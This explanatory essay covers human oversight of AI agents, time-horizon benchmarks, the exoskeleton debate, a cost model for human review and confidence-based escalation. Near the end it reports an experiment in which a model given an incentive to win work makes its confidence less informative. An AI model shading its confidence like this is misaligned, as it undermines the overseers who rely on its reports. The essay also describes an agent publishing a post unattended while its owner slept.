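# Keeping a human in the loop or automating fully as AI gets better at planning and acting

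## The places a person can occupy around an AI system

People can oversee an automatic system by approving its output, watching it work or checking its results afterwards. Psychologists and engineers were already studying how large a part people should play in air traffic control in the early 1950s. The question has returned because many AI systems now do more than produce an answer for someone to read. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's payment software. As agents take on longer tasks and make more of the choices themselves, people disagree about whether AI is still a tool that helps workers or a system that can work without them.

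### Three arrangements

People disagree partly because they use "human in the loop" to mean different things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it for any arrangement in which people take an active part in a system's operation, including by labelling data. They trace the phrase to several origins. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's corrections become training data.

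A narrower sense of "human in the loop" is more useful for working out who controls an outcome. It means that a person must decide or approve before the system's output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, the system acts with no person approving or watching individual cases.

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and an invoice arrives from a timber merchant. The agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, confirms from the warehouse records that the timber came, and prepares a bank transfer. With a human in the loop, the transfer waits until a clerk compares the invoice with the order and approves the payment. With a human on the loop, the agent schedules the transfer for five o'clock, and it goes out unless the clerk, who can see the day's pending payments on a screen,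 stops it. Under full automation, the agent sends the money as soon as the paperwork matches, and perhaps nobody at the firm ever looks at the invoice.

The easiest way to tell the arrangements apart is to consider what happens when the clerk overseeing an AI payment system is off sick. With a human in the loop, no payments go out because the clerk must approve each one, whereas with a human on the loop, they all go out unless someone stops them, including payments to any fraudster who sent a convincing invoice. Watching the payments helps only if the clerk has time to intervene. If a transfer took two seconds and the bank could not recall it, the clerk could do little about a bad payment even after spotting it.

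Full automation still leaves people with work to do. Somebody at the furniture maker chose the goal of paying on time and taking any discount for early payment. Somebody set limits, such as no transfers above £10,000 and no changes to a supplier's bank details. An auditor traces a few hundred payments back to deliveries each quarter. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) offer a way to write down limits on an agent by dividing its authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They point out that ordinary access control governs only the data. An agent may have wide access to data but little authority to act, for example if it can read every invoice but cannot change a bank account number.

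Real firms mix these arrangements. If the agent pays ordinary invoices alone but asks the clerk before paying any that quote a new bank account, the firm has full automation for most cases and a human in the loop for a few. This is called escalation, which means sending only selected cases to a person, usually the uncertain or high-stakes ones. It depends on detecting which cases are unusual.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

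In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained a short list of what people and machines each do better. On the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, and doing many things at once. Designers drew a simple rule from the list, assigning each job to whichever did it better.

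Some entries are now out of date, most obviously pattern perception. A bigger problem is that the recipe assumes work can be divided without losing anything. A clerk who used to pay invoices and now only approves them has a different job, and may be worse at noticing a strange invoice because they no longer handle ordinary ones.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, replaced the choice between human control and full automation with a ten-level scale. At the lowest level the person does the whole job, then hands it to the computer to implement. A little higher, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level five the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, which is a human in the loop. At level six it tells the person in time to stop it, which is a human on the loop. From level seven upwards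 the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what people learn afterwards. An audit is possible at level eight because the computer reports what it did whenever a person asks, but at level nine the computer chooses what to report, so the audit is only as good as those choices.

A single number still doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, split the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and gave each function its own level of automation. The furniture maker's agent might gather and analyse information without help while the clerk still decides whether to pay. Darapaneni and colleagues make a similar division for AI agents, distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution.

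### Planning decisions and execution decisions

The four functions describe one pass through a task. An agent makes many passes, and over a long job the difference between planning and execution decisions starts to matter. Planning decisions determine what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished. Execution decisions determine how to carry out a plan, such as which file to change or which command to run. For the timber invoice, the firm made the planning decisions long ago when it chose to pay what it owes once the paperwork matches. The agent only has to match the invoice to its purchase order and work out what reference to put on the transfer.

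Now suppose the firm tells the agent to get the supplier accounts in order by year-end, without saying what "in order" means. The agent must decide whether to start with the oldest debts or the largest, whether to chase a missing delivery note or write it off, whether two suppliers with nearly the same name are one company, and when to stop.

Agents change what a human reviewer has to judge. With older systems, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, oversight concerned a single output such as a risk score, and the reviewer mainly had to decide whether it was correct. Language models made correctness harder to judge, because a long text or a piece of code often has no single right answer to compare it with. Agents add intermediate steps to review, including reasoning traces, choices of tool, the inputs to each tool, and revisions of the plan. These arrive faster than anyone can read them,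 and the reviewer is often also the user, who wants the job done.

Besides having a large volume of actions to review, a person can approve every execution decision without seeing the planning decision that mattered. Say the agent wrongly concludes on the first morning that the two merchants are the same company, and merges their records. Each of the next forty payments matches an invoice and goes to the account on file, so they all look right to a clerk who approves them one by one. The mistake was the merge, which never came up for approval. To find it, the clerk would have to ask what else the agent could have done that morning, and answering that takes nearly as much knowledge of the accounts as doing the job.

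The obvious remedy is to read the plan before the agent starts, which helps as far as the agent keeps to the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and they count this among the shortcuts that weaken oversight. A plan for the supplier accounts written before anyone noticed that some had near-identical names would not mention merging them.

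### The time horizon

How pressing all this is depends on how long a task an agent can finish. The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and records how long the successful ones take. It runs the agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If a task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

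P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023, or about every 4.3 months, so the pace seems to have picked up, though the two estimates use different sets of tasks. METR needed the new set because, as it had warned in May, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old one.

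The 27-hour figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can safely run alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near an agent's 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks the agent does reliably could hand those over without supervision. Usually it does not know, and running the agent again doesn't help on tasks it always fails.

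Whether a 50% success rate is good enough for unsupervised use depends on how hard the results are to check. If an automatic test can identify the failures, the system is quite usable with nobody watching, because the firm can discard them. But when the only way to check a result is to redo the work, an unsupervised system leaves the firm unable to tell which half of the output is wrong.

Requiring higher reliability also means limiting the system to much shorter tasks. If β is 1, a round number used to simplify the arithmetic and not METR's estimate, the curve for the 27-hour horizon gives 80% success at 6 hours 45 minutes and 99% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Even 99% success would mean one wrong payment in every hundred invoices.

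METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who set the times know little of the background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Because someone else has already decided what to do and what counts as finished, the horizon measures only execution and whatever planning an agent does towards that fixed goal. According to METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, none involves dealing with other autonomous agents, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few. Paying invoices is different, because later correct transfers don't recover money sent to a fraudster.

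Witkin seems to go too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed unaided at real tasks that the company's researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's results show the same upward trend, but OpenAI's are at a far lower level, with roughly even odds of success on tasks about a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. Some of that gap must come from whose time each organization counts, since an expert who knows the project works much faster than a newcomer.

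The gap widens at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that the 80% horizon forecasters would infer from METR's benchmark is 33 times the OpenAI figure, so the adjustment would have to be very wrong to close the gap.

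Planning seems to lag too. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is largely a matter of deciding what is worth measuring. Its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### Reasons for keeping a person

Time horizons mostly concern how often the system makes mistakes, but people stay involved for other reasons too. A person can catch the system's errors, provided they notice them. A person can supply preferences that nobody wrote down, as when the clerk knows that the firm always pays one struggling upholsterer early. A person can be accountable, so that anyone harmed by a bad decision has someone who must answer for it. And a person can keep the power to stop the system if it starts doing something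 its owners never wanted.

If an agent matched invoices more accurately than any clerk, the clerk would have few errors to catch. But the upholsterer would still want to be paid early, and the firm would still need someone to answer the phone when a payment went to the wrong merchant.

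## The claim that AI is an exoskeleton for workers

Some factories give workers exoskeletons, suits that take part of the load of lifting things overhead. The worker still decides what to lift and where to put it. People who call AI an exoskeleton mean that it helps office workers do more while leaving direction and judgement to them. If this is right, a firm has a reason to keep its clerk even when the AI makes few mistakes, because the two can do more together than either could alone. Researchers tested one version of the idea on consultants in 2024. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy turned a slightly different version into advice for software designers in 2025, and in early 2026 a software vendor used a third to argue against autonomous agents.

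### An experiment on consultants

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) could do data scientists' work with help from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. In the spring of 2024, they randomly split 986 volunteers into two groups. One group got ChatGPT and a short training in using it for technical problems. The other got training in using Google and web resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About half the volunteers dropped out, at similar rates in both groups, which left 487 in the main analysis. Separately, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI to set the benchmark.

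Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks. The coding task was to write a Python program that cleaned and merged two sets of sales data and picked out the top customers. The statistics task was to find mistakes in an analysis plan of the kind ChatGPT produces, and to interpret plots and probabilities. The prediction task was to build a model from past football results and judge how predictable each match had been.

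In *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, BCG's own account of the experiment, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) report that the consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the others on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. They were still 14 points behind the data scientists on coding, 12 behind on statistics and further behind on prediction. Consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the coding benchmark with ChatGPT, compared with 29% without it.

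Participants did not keep the new ability once they stopped using ChatGPT. When everyone later answered five technical questions without it, the group that had used it did no better than the other. Participants had only ninety minutes to learn and had not been told to expect a test, so people who use AI for months may well learn more. The ChatGPT users also judged the model's abilities less accurately. On four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, such as choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did.

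Sack and colleagues define an exoskeleton as a tool that lets workers do better than either they or the AI could alone. The experiment tested only whether consultants with ChatGPT did better than consultants without it. It had no group in which ChatGPT worked alone, because BCG and OpenAI had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. This made sense in 2024, since the consultants could otherwise have just copied ChatGPT's answers. But it means that the advantage of consultants with ChatGPT over ChatGPT alone was built into the tasks, so it isn't a finding.

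The condition is also weaker than it looks. ChatGPT alone failed the coding task because its final answer was wrong, but almost all the consultants failed by that standard too. Only five of the 167 who submitted coding work with ChatGPT's help got a perfect score. The 49-point gain comes from a more generous measure, the share of ten steps that a person got right. Wiles and colleagues would have needed ChatGPT's own score on those steps to find out how much the consultants added.

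Public models have since reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, so a well-specified 90-minute coding job is now well within range of an agent working alone. A consultant who repeated the experiment with a current agent might match the data scientists while contributing nothing, and the gap between people with and without AI would look even larger. The original result is still good evidence of augmentation, meaning that a person does better with AI than without it, but a firm can't use it today to judge whether the person improves on what the AI would do alone.

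### Karpathy's suit and slider

Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and used to run AI at the carmaker Tesla. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students in June 2025, he compared AI to the suit worn by the film hero Iron Man. The suit augments the person wearing it, but in some of the films it also acts as an agent and flies around by itself. He wanted software to offer the same range through an "autonomy slider". His example was Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. At the lowest setting, it completes the line a programmer is typing. Higher settings let it rewrite a selected passage, then a whole file, and the highest lets it change anything in the project.

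Karpathy advised staying near the bottom for serious work, because a person has to verify what the AI generates. An agent can produce a thousand lines of code in moments, but the work moves only as fast as someone can check them for bugs and security holes. To keep the AI "on the leash", as he put it, he recommended specific instructions, small changes, and displays that mark added and deleted lines in colour so that a programmer can approve or reject them with a keystroke.

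Karpathy expected close human supervision of AI to give way to greater autonomy over roughly a decade, and he told designers to build products that could become more autonomous.

Karpathy moved his own slider much sooner. In October 2025 he was still dismissing agents, saying "they just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. By December agents were writing about 80% of his code, up from 20% a month earlier. The following March, Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, quoted him as saying he had typed hardly a line since December.

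Karpathy kept checking the work, though. He warned programmers to watch agents "like a hawk", because they now made subtle conceptual errors, such as building on a wrong assumption, instead of simple syntax errors. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, quotes an interview in which Karpathy said professionals are as responsible for their software as they ever were. One expert's habits are thin evidence about how well this works for everyone else, but they do suggest that someone can hand over nearly all the typing and still see AI as an exoskeleton.

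### A vendor's argument

Kasava's *Stop Thinking of AI as a Coworker. It's an Exoskeleton* makes the claim more firmly. Kasava sells software that analyses code and customer calls for product teams and leaves the decisions to them, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. Much of the essay is about real exoskeletons. Ford's factory workers raise their arms about 4,600 times a day in assisted vests, and injuries fell by 83% in the units that used them. These examples make the comparison vivid but don't show that AI resembles a vest, and Kasava offers no test of its approach against an autonomous agent.

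Kasava's better argument is that autonomous agents fail because they lack knowledge that people have but don't write down. An agent may not know that the largest clients care more about reliability than speed, or that the team decided last quarter to drop a feature that customers still use. Kasava therefore recommends breaking jobs into small tasks, giving each to an agent that does one thing reliably, and leaving people to decide what to build. When something goes wrong, the team can see which part failed.

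However, firms can write context down. Kasava's own product combines a company's records with priorities its staff enter, and the better it does this, the less context an agent would lack.

### Four premises

The exoskeleton framing holds only if the tool has no plan of its own, the worker supplies direction and judgement, the worker can tell when the output is wrong, and the worker and tool together do better than either alone.

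An exoskeleton vest worn by a factory worker does no planning. ChatGPT in 2024 needed a person to give it a task, but it was already helping with planning decisions. Consultants who used it were 15 percentage points more likely to choose a suitable machine-learning method and apply it properly, and many did so by brainstorming with it. An agent told to put a firm's supplier accounts in order does much more of the planning, since it decides which records to merge and when to stop.

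Kasava applies the framing even to OpenClaw, software for running agents that manage their users' email, files and calendars, which it describes as an extension of human decision making. Almost any system with an owner would fit that description. *Build your exoskeleton*, a forum post about delegating one's life to a workforce of AIs, stretches the word further by comparing that workforce to the four million federal employees and soldiers who amplify an American president's decisions. If the word covers a government workforce, it no longer distinguishes a tool from a staff.

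The experiment gives some support to the idea that workers contribute direction. Among consultants with ChatGPT, those with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices on all three tasks, even where the task involved no coding. Sack and colleagues attribute this to a habit of breaking problems into parts that a person can check. They may be right, but the experiment didn't assign coding experience at random, and people who learn to code may differ in other ways. The consultants gained most on the coding task, where they had the least to decide because the experimenters had already done much of the planning and supplied detailed guidelines on how to clean the data. They stayed furthest behind the data scientists on the prediction task, where they had to choose a method themselves. Sack and colleagues observe that ChatGPT tended to misunderstand the goal when someone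 pasted in that whole task at once.

Recognising bad output takes knowledge that the worker may not have. The consultants had an advantage on the coding task because they clean data in other programs and knew roughly what a correct result should look like. Their inflated view of ChatGPT seems to have done little harm in the experiment, since those who were overconfident at the outset gained only slightly less from using it. The evidence on checking ordinary office documents looks less reassuring. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. When told that an AI tool had drafted the documents, managers averaged 0.48 out of 1 on a score combining the share of errors they found with the share of their objections that were right.

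The remaining claim is synergy, meaning that the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's research arm, wants businesses to treat the augmented worker, human and AI together, as their unit of analysis. This is reasonable for a manager deciding who can take on a job, but it is a poor way to find out whether the human is still contributing. That requires an experiment that measures the person, the AI and the pair separately.

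These four premises weaken unevenly as autonomy increases on Karpathy's slider. All four are plausible at the lowest setting. At higher settings, the tool makes its own plan, and the worker's direction shrinks to stating the goal and accepting the result. The advantage of combining worker and tool lasts only while models are fallible. But the worker's ability to spot errors matters more at each higher setting, because the changes to check get larger. Karpathy admits that he is losing his ability to write code by hand, but he expects to stay good at reviewing it because he regards the two as separate skills. If he is wrong, workers could get worse at spotting errors just as that ability becomes more important.

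### Coworkers, and suits with nobody inside

AI companies increasingly sell agents as colleagues. *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a platform through which firms can "hire" AI coworkers that plan, act and solve problems. Each agent gets onboarding, feedback, its own identity and a set of permissions, much as a new employee would. OpenAI agrees with Kasava that agents fail because they lack context. Kasava would therefore keep the decisions with people, whereas OpenAI supplies the missing context by connecting the agent to the firm's databases, ticketing systems and internal software.

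The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. One of OpenAI's examples is a manufacturer whose engineers spent about four hours tracing the cause of each failed hardware test. Frontier's agents now search the logs, documents and code, and within minutes propose the most likely cause and a next step. An engineer who reads the proposal and decides what to do works much as Kasava recommends. Karpathy has used both images, and Willison (2025) quotes him describing an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern".

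The label may still affect how carefully people check. In their experiment on managers, Wiles and colleagues varied whether the documents were attributed to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Across all 813 participants, the label made no detectable difference. But among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts (23% of those surveyed), calling the AI an employee lowered the review score by 16% and raised requests for a second review from 50% to about 72%. These managers also assigned themselves 9 percentage points less responsibility for the documents and the AI 8 points more. Describing the author as a human employee produced no such drop in checking.

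Press coverage has made this finding sound more general than it is. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when an "AI employee" had supposedly done the work, but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in one subgroup. The summary in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) also leaves this out, while *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass) does mention it. If about 23% of the 813 participants were in the subgroup, only about 60 of them saw each label, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Because everyone reviewed the same documents, the experiment tests how the label affects reviewers, not whether agents can do a colleague's job.

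*Neither Coworker Nor Exoskeleton*, a blog post replying to Kasava's essay, rejects both metaphors. Its narrator is an AI agent running on OpenClaw. A scheduled job supposedly started the agent at five in the morning, and it read the essay, then wrote and published a reply while its owner slept. The narrator objects that an exoskeleton needs a wearer, and it had none while it did this. It adds that its mistakes differ from mechanical failures. It says it once invented a reference to a nonexistent tool and carried the error from session to session in its memory files.

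Readers can't confirm from the post how much of this happened without a person. Even according to the post, somebody scheduled the job and built constraints to stop the agent from repeating itself, as people still do under full automation. The proposed alternative is a set of graded permissions, with some actions free, some needing confirmation and some forbidden, which is escalation with a few outright bans added. But the objection does count against Kasava's claim that everything an agent does extends a human decision, because the owner had made no decision about this article.

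### Whether AI makes expertise more valuable

Neither image shows whether workers end up better off. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) instead examine how a technology changes the value of human expertise. Expertise earns money when a valuable activity requires it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but American controllers earn about three and a half times as much because their training takes years, while a crossing guard's takes a few days at most. The economists sort technologies into five categories and call those that make expertise more valuable "pro-worker".

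| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their present tasks faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automation: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
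| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers do experts' tasks | A clip-on blood oxygen meter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: people do work that did not exist before | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises | Yes |

A literal exoskeleton belongs in the same row as the cable stripper, and it could raise or lower pay. Electricians who install cable twice as fast can still earn less if the price of installation falls by more than demand grows. ChatGPT in the BCG experiment looks more like the oxygen meter. It let consultants do work that BCG would otherwise have given to data scientists, which is good for the consultants and possibly bad for the data scientists.

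The presence of a human worker is also weak evidence that AI acts as an exoskeleton. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance, all of which leave the physical work to a person. One advises trained mechanics on difficult repairs, and another helps them learn to service spacecraft. The third directs untrained workers through every step, so the airline no longer needs mechanics' skills or has to pay for them. This third tool reverses the roles of an exoskeleton and its wearer, because the AI plans the work and the person supplies the physical effort.

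Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in most expert work. They argue that an automatic system has to be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor even though it is far from infallible. The comparison is too favorable to AI, because a stethoscope supplies a sound for the doctor to interpret, while a language model can supply a finished diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis helps only a doctor who notices the error. Automation can also work despite many failures if a simple test catches them.

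The same tool can fall into different categories depending on how an employer uses it. American patent examiners now have AI that searches for earlier inventions. In its account of the framework, MIT Sloan explains that if the tool only speeds up the search, the patent office needs less of the examiners' time. If examiners use it to analyse applications more deeply, their judgement becomes more valuable. Checking AI output could also become a new kind of expertise. BCG's researchers suggest putting an experienced data scientist on teams of consultants to review their AI-assisted work. Such reviewers would be scarce, but employers will pay for them only where their checking improves the results.

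## When a human check improves on the AI alone

A reviewer corrects some of the AI's errors, costs money, and now and then changes a right answer into a wrong one. Whether the reviewer is worth having depends on six quantities:

- p, the AI's error rate
- d, the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and corrects
- f, the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones
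- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches
- M, the loss from a false override
- c, the cost of one review

### What one review is worth

With nobody checking, the firm expects to lose pL on each case. With a reviewer, it still loses L on the errors that slip through, loses M on the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, and pays c every time. The expected loss becomes

p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fM + c

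Review pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c

If only accuracy matters, every wrong answer is equally bad and the cost of the review can be ignored. The condition is then d/f > (1 − p)/p. If the AI makes errors in 10% of cases, the catch rate must be more than 9 times the false override rate. If it makes errors in 1% of cases, the catch rate must be more than 99 times as high. A reviewer whose catch rate and false override rate stay the same can therefore improve a mediocre system but make a good one worse.

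As a made-up example, suppose the furniture maker's agent gets 10% of payments wrong. An uncaught error costs £1,000, wrongly changing a correct payment costs £200 because the supplier is paid late, and each review takes £10 of the clerk's time. If the clerk catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct payments, review saves the firm an average of £46.40 per invoice.

Suppose a better agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, and the clerk catches just 40% of the errors, since people watch less closely when a machine rarely fails. Review then loses the firm about £10 per invoice. Over 10,000 invoices, the agent makes 100 errors. The clerk fixes 40 but introduces errors into 198 correct payments, which leaves 258 wrong payments instead of 100. Inattention explains only a small part of the loss, because a clerk who still caught 60% of the errors would lose the firm about £8 per invoice.

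If an uncaught error costs £10,000, the same inattentive clerk is worth about £26 per invoice. The clerk still more than doubles the number of mistakes, but each mistake the clerk adds costs £200, while each one the clerk catches would have cost £10,000.

| Illustrative case | Saved by catching errors | Lost to false overrides | Cost of review | Net gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% errors, 60% caught, L = £1,000 | £60.00 | £3.60 | £10 | £46.40 |
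| 1% errors, 40% caught, L = £1,000 | £4.00 | £3.96 | £10 | −£9.96 |
| 1% errors, 40% caught, L = £10,000 | £40.00 | £3.96 | £10 | £26.04 |

Review breaks even when the error rate p equals (fM + c)/(dL + fM). For the clerk who catches 40% of errors, the break-even rate is about 3.5% when an error costs £1,000 and 0.35% when it costs £10,000.

A firm can't use any of this without knowing p, and estimating it takes a lot of careful checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical rule. If k audited cases contain no errors, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3/k. To show that the agent's error rate is under 0.35%, the furniture maker would have to audit more than 850 payments and find no errors.

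The false override rate is easy to overlook because a firm that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will always conclude that the reviewers help. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that firms using AI to read invoices and bank statements record four outcomes separately: errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer changes (false overrides), and ambiguous cases the reviewer passes on to someone else. The proposal is theoretical and includes no data on how often each outcome occurs.

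The formula multiplies averages, so its result is misleading if the costliest errors are also the hardest to spot. A fraudulent invoice, for example, is expensive to pay and designed to look ordinary. The catch rate also depends on what the firm asks the person to approve. It would be close to zero for the payments that followed the agent's mistaken merger of two merchants' records, but probably much higher for the merger itself.

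### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Escalating only the riskiest cases to a person can be worthwhile even when reviewing every case loses money. For the agent that gets 1% of payments wrong at £1,000 an error, suppose that 5% of the invoices hold 80% of the errors. These might be invoices that quote a new bank account or a total that doesn't match the order. If they are flagged for review, 16% of the flagged invoices will be wrong. If errors that common bring the clerk back to catching 60% of them, reviewing a flagged invoice gains about £83. Reviewing one of the others, only 0.2% of which are wrong, would lose about £13.

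Accuracy improves as well. If the clerk reviews only the flagged invoices, about 60 payments in 10,000 are wrong, compared with 100 if nobody reviews any and 258 if the clerk reviews them all. Proposals to let AI choose which mammograms need a second radiologist use the same reasoning.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out where to draw the line for an agent that can estimate its own chance of being right. It should escalate whenever that chance is below

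1 − (cost of a person's time / cost of an error)

If a review costs £10 and an error costs £1,000, the agent should escalate any case where it is less than 99% sure, provided the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is a clerk who catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct payments, review is worth less and the threshold drops to about 96.5%.

Escalation depends on the AI, or some rule applied to its output, being able to pick out the cases likely to be wrong. If the flags were random, the flagged invoices would have the same 1% error rate as the rest, and reviewing them would lose money. But the flags don't have to be very good. Even with the clerk who catches 40%, reviewing the flagged 5% of invoices makes money once they contain about 17% of the errors. The other 83% of errors would go out unreviewed, so a firm can profit from escalation that does little for safety.

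Escalation also assumes that the person does better than the AI on the flagged cases, but cases that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too.

### Whether AI systems know when they are unsure

An AI's confidence scores can rank cases well without being accurate as probabilities. They rank well if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones, and they are calibrated if, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Good ranking is enough for sending the least confident 5% of cases to a person, but sending every case below 99% confidence requires calibration.

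AI confidence estimates are poorly calibrated, especially those from agents. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of completing a task, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its own work gave the best-calibrated estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same overconfidence but finds that confidence scores are still useful for ranking.

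DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated its accuracy at 80% and was right 78% of the time, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

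The models also differed in how cautious they were when told how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone above about 53%, while several others usually escalated even at 90%. After training, one model made the right choice nearly every time when it had the accuracy figure, and about 84% of the time without it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have therefore shown that a model can learn to weigh the consequences of acting alone against those of escalating, but the harder problem of estimating the chance of error remains.

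Ranking answers by the AI's confidence can also fail, particularly if the AI has an incentive to sound sure. In an experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model answered multiple-choice maths questions and reported its confidence, first with nothing at stake and then in a game that gave it an incentive to get the work. With nothing at stake, its average confidence was 0.285 higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In the game, the gap shrank to 0.139. A firm could create the same incentive by rewarding an agent for the number of invoices it handles without human help.

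Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested escalating questions from an AI to people, using questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% right, and people got 49.9% by majority vote. Escalating questions based on confidence scores raised accuracy to just 69.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant. A perfect rule for choosing which questions to escalate could have gained far more, because the AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions. But confidence scores didn't identify those questions, and on the deception tasks they were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

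The people in that experiment often didn't help on the hard cases. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it got 37.7% right and people working alone got 28.4%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their score rose to 38.3%, mostly because they accepted correct suggestions rather than overruling wrong ones. But Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public, and specialists might have done much better.

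*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a quiz tournament with 23 expert players and 16 AI agents. Mixed teams beat both the people alone and the AI alone. When players and agents disagreed, the agents' confidence scores were close to useless, so the players probably relied mostly on their own knowledge to decide which answer was right.

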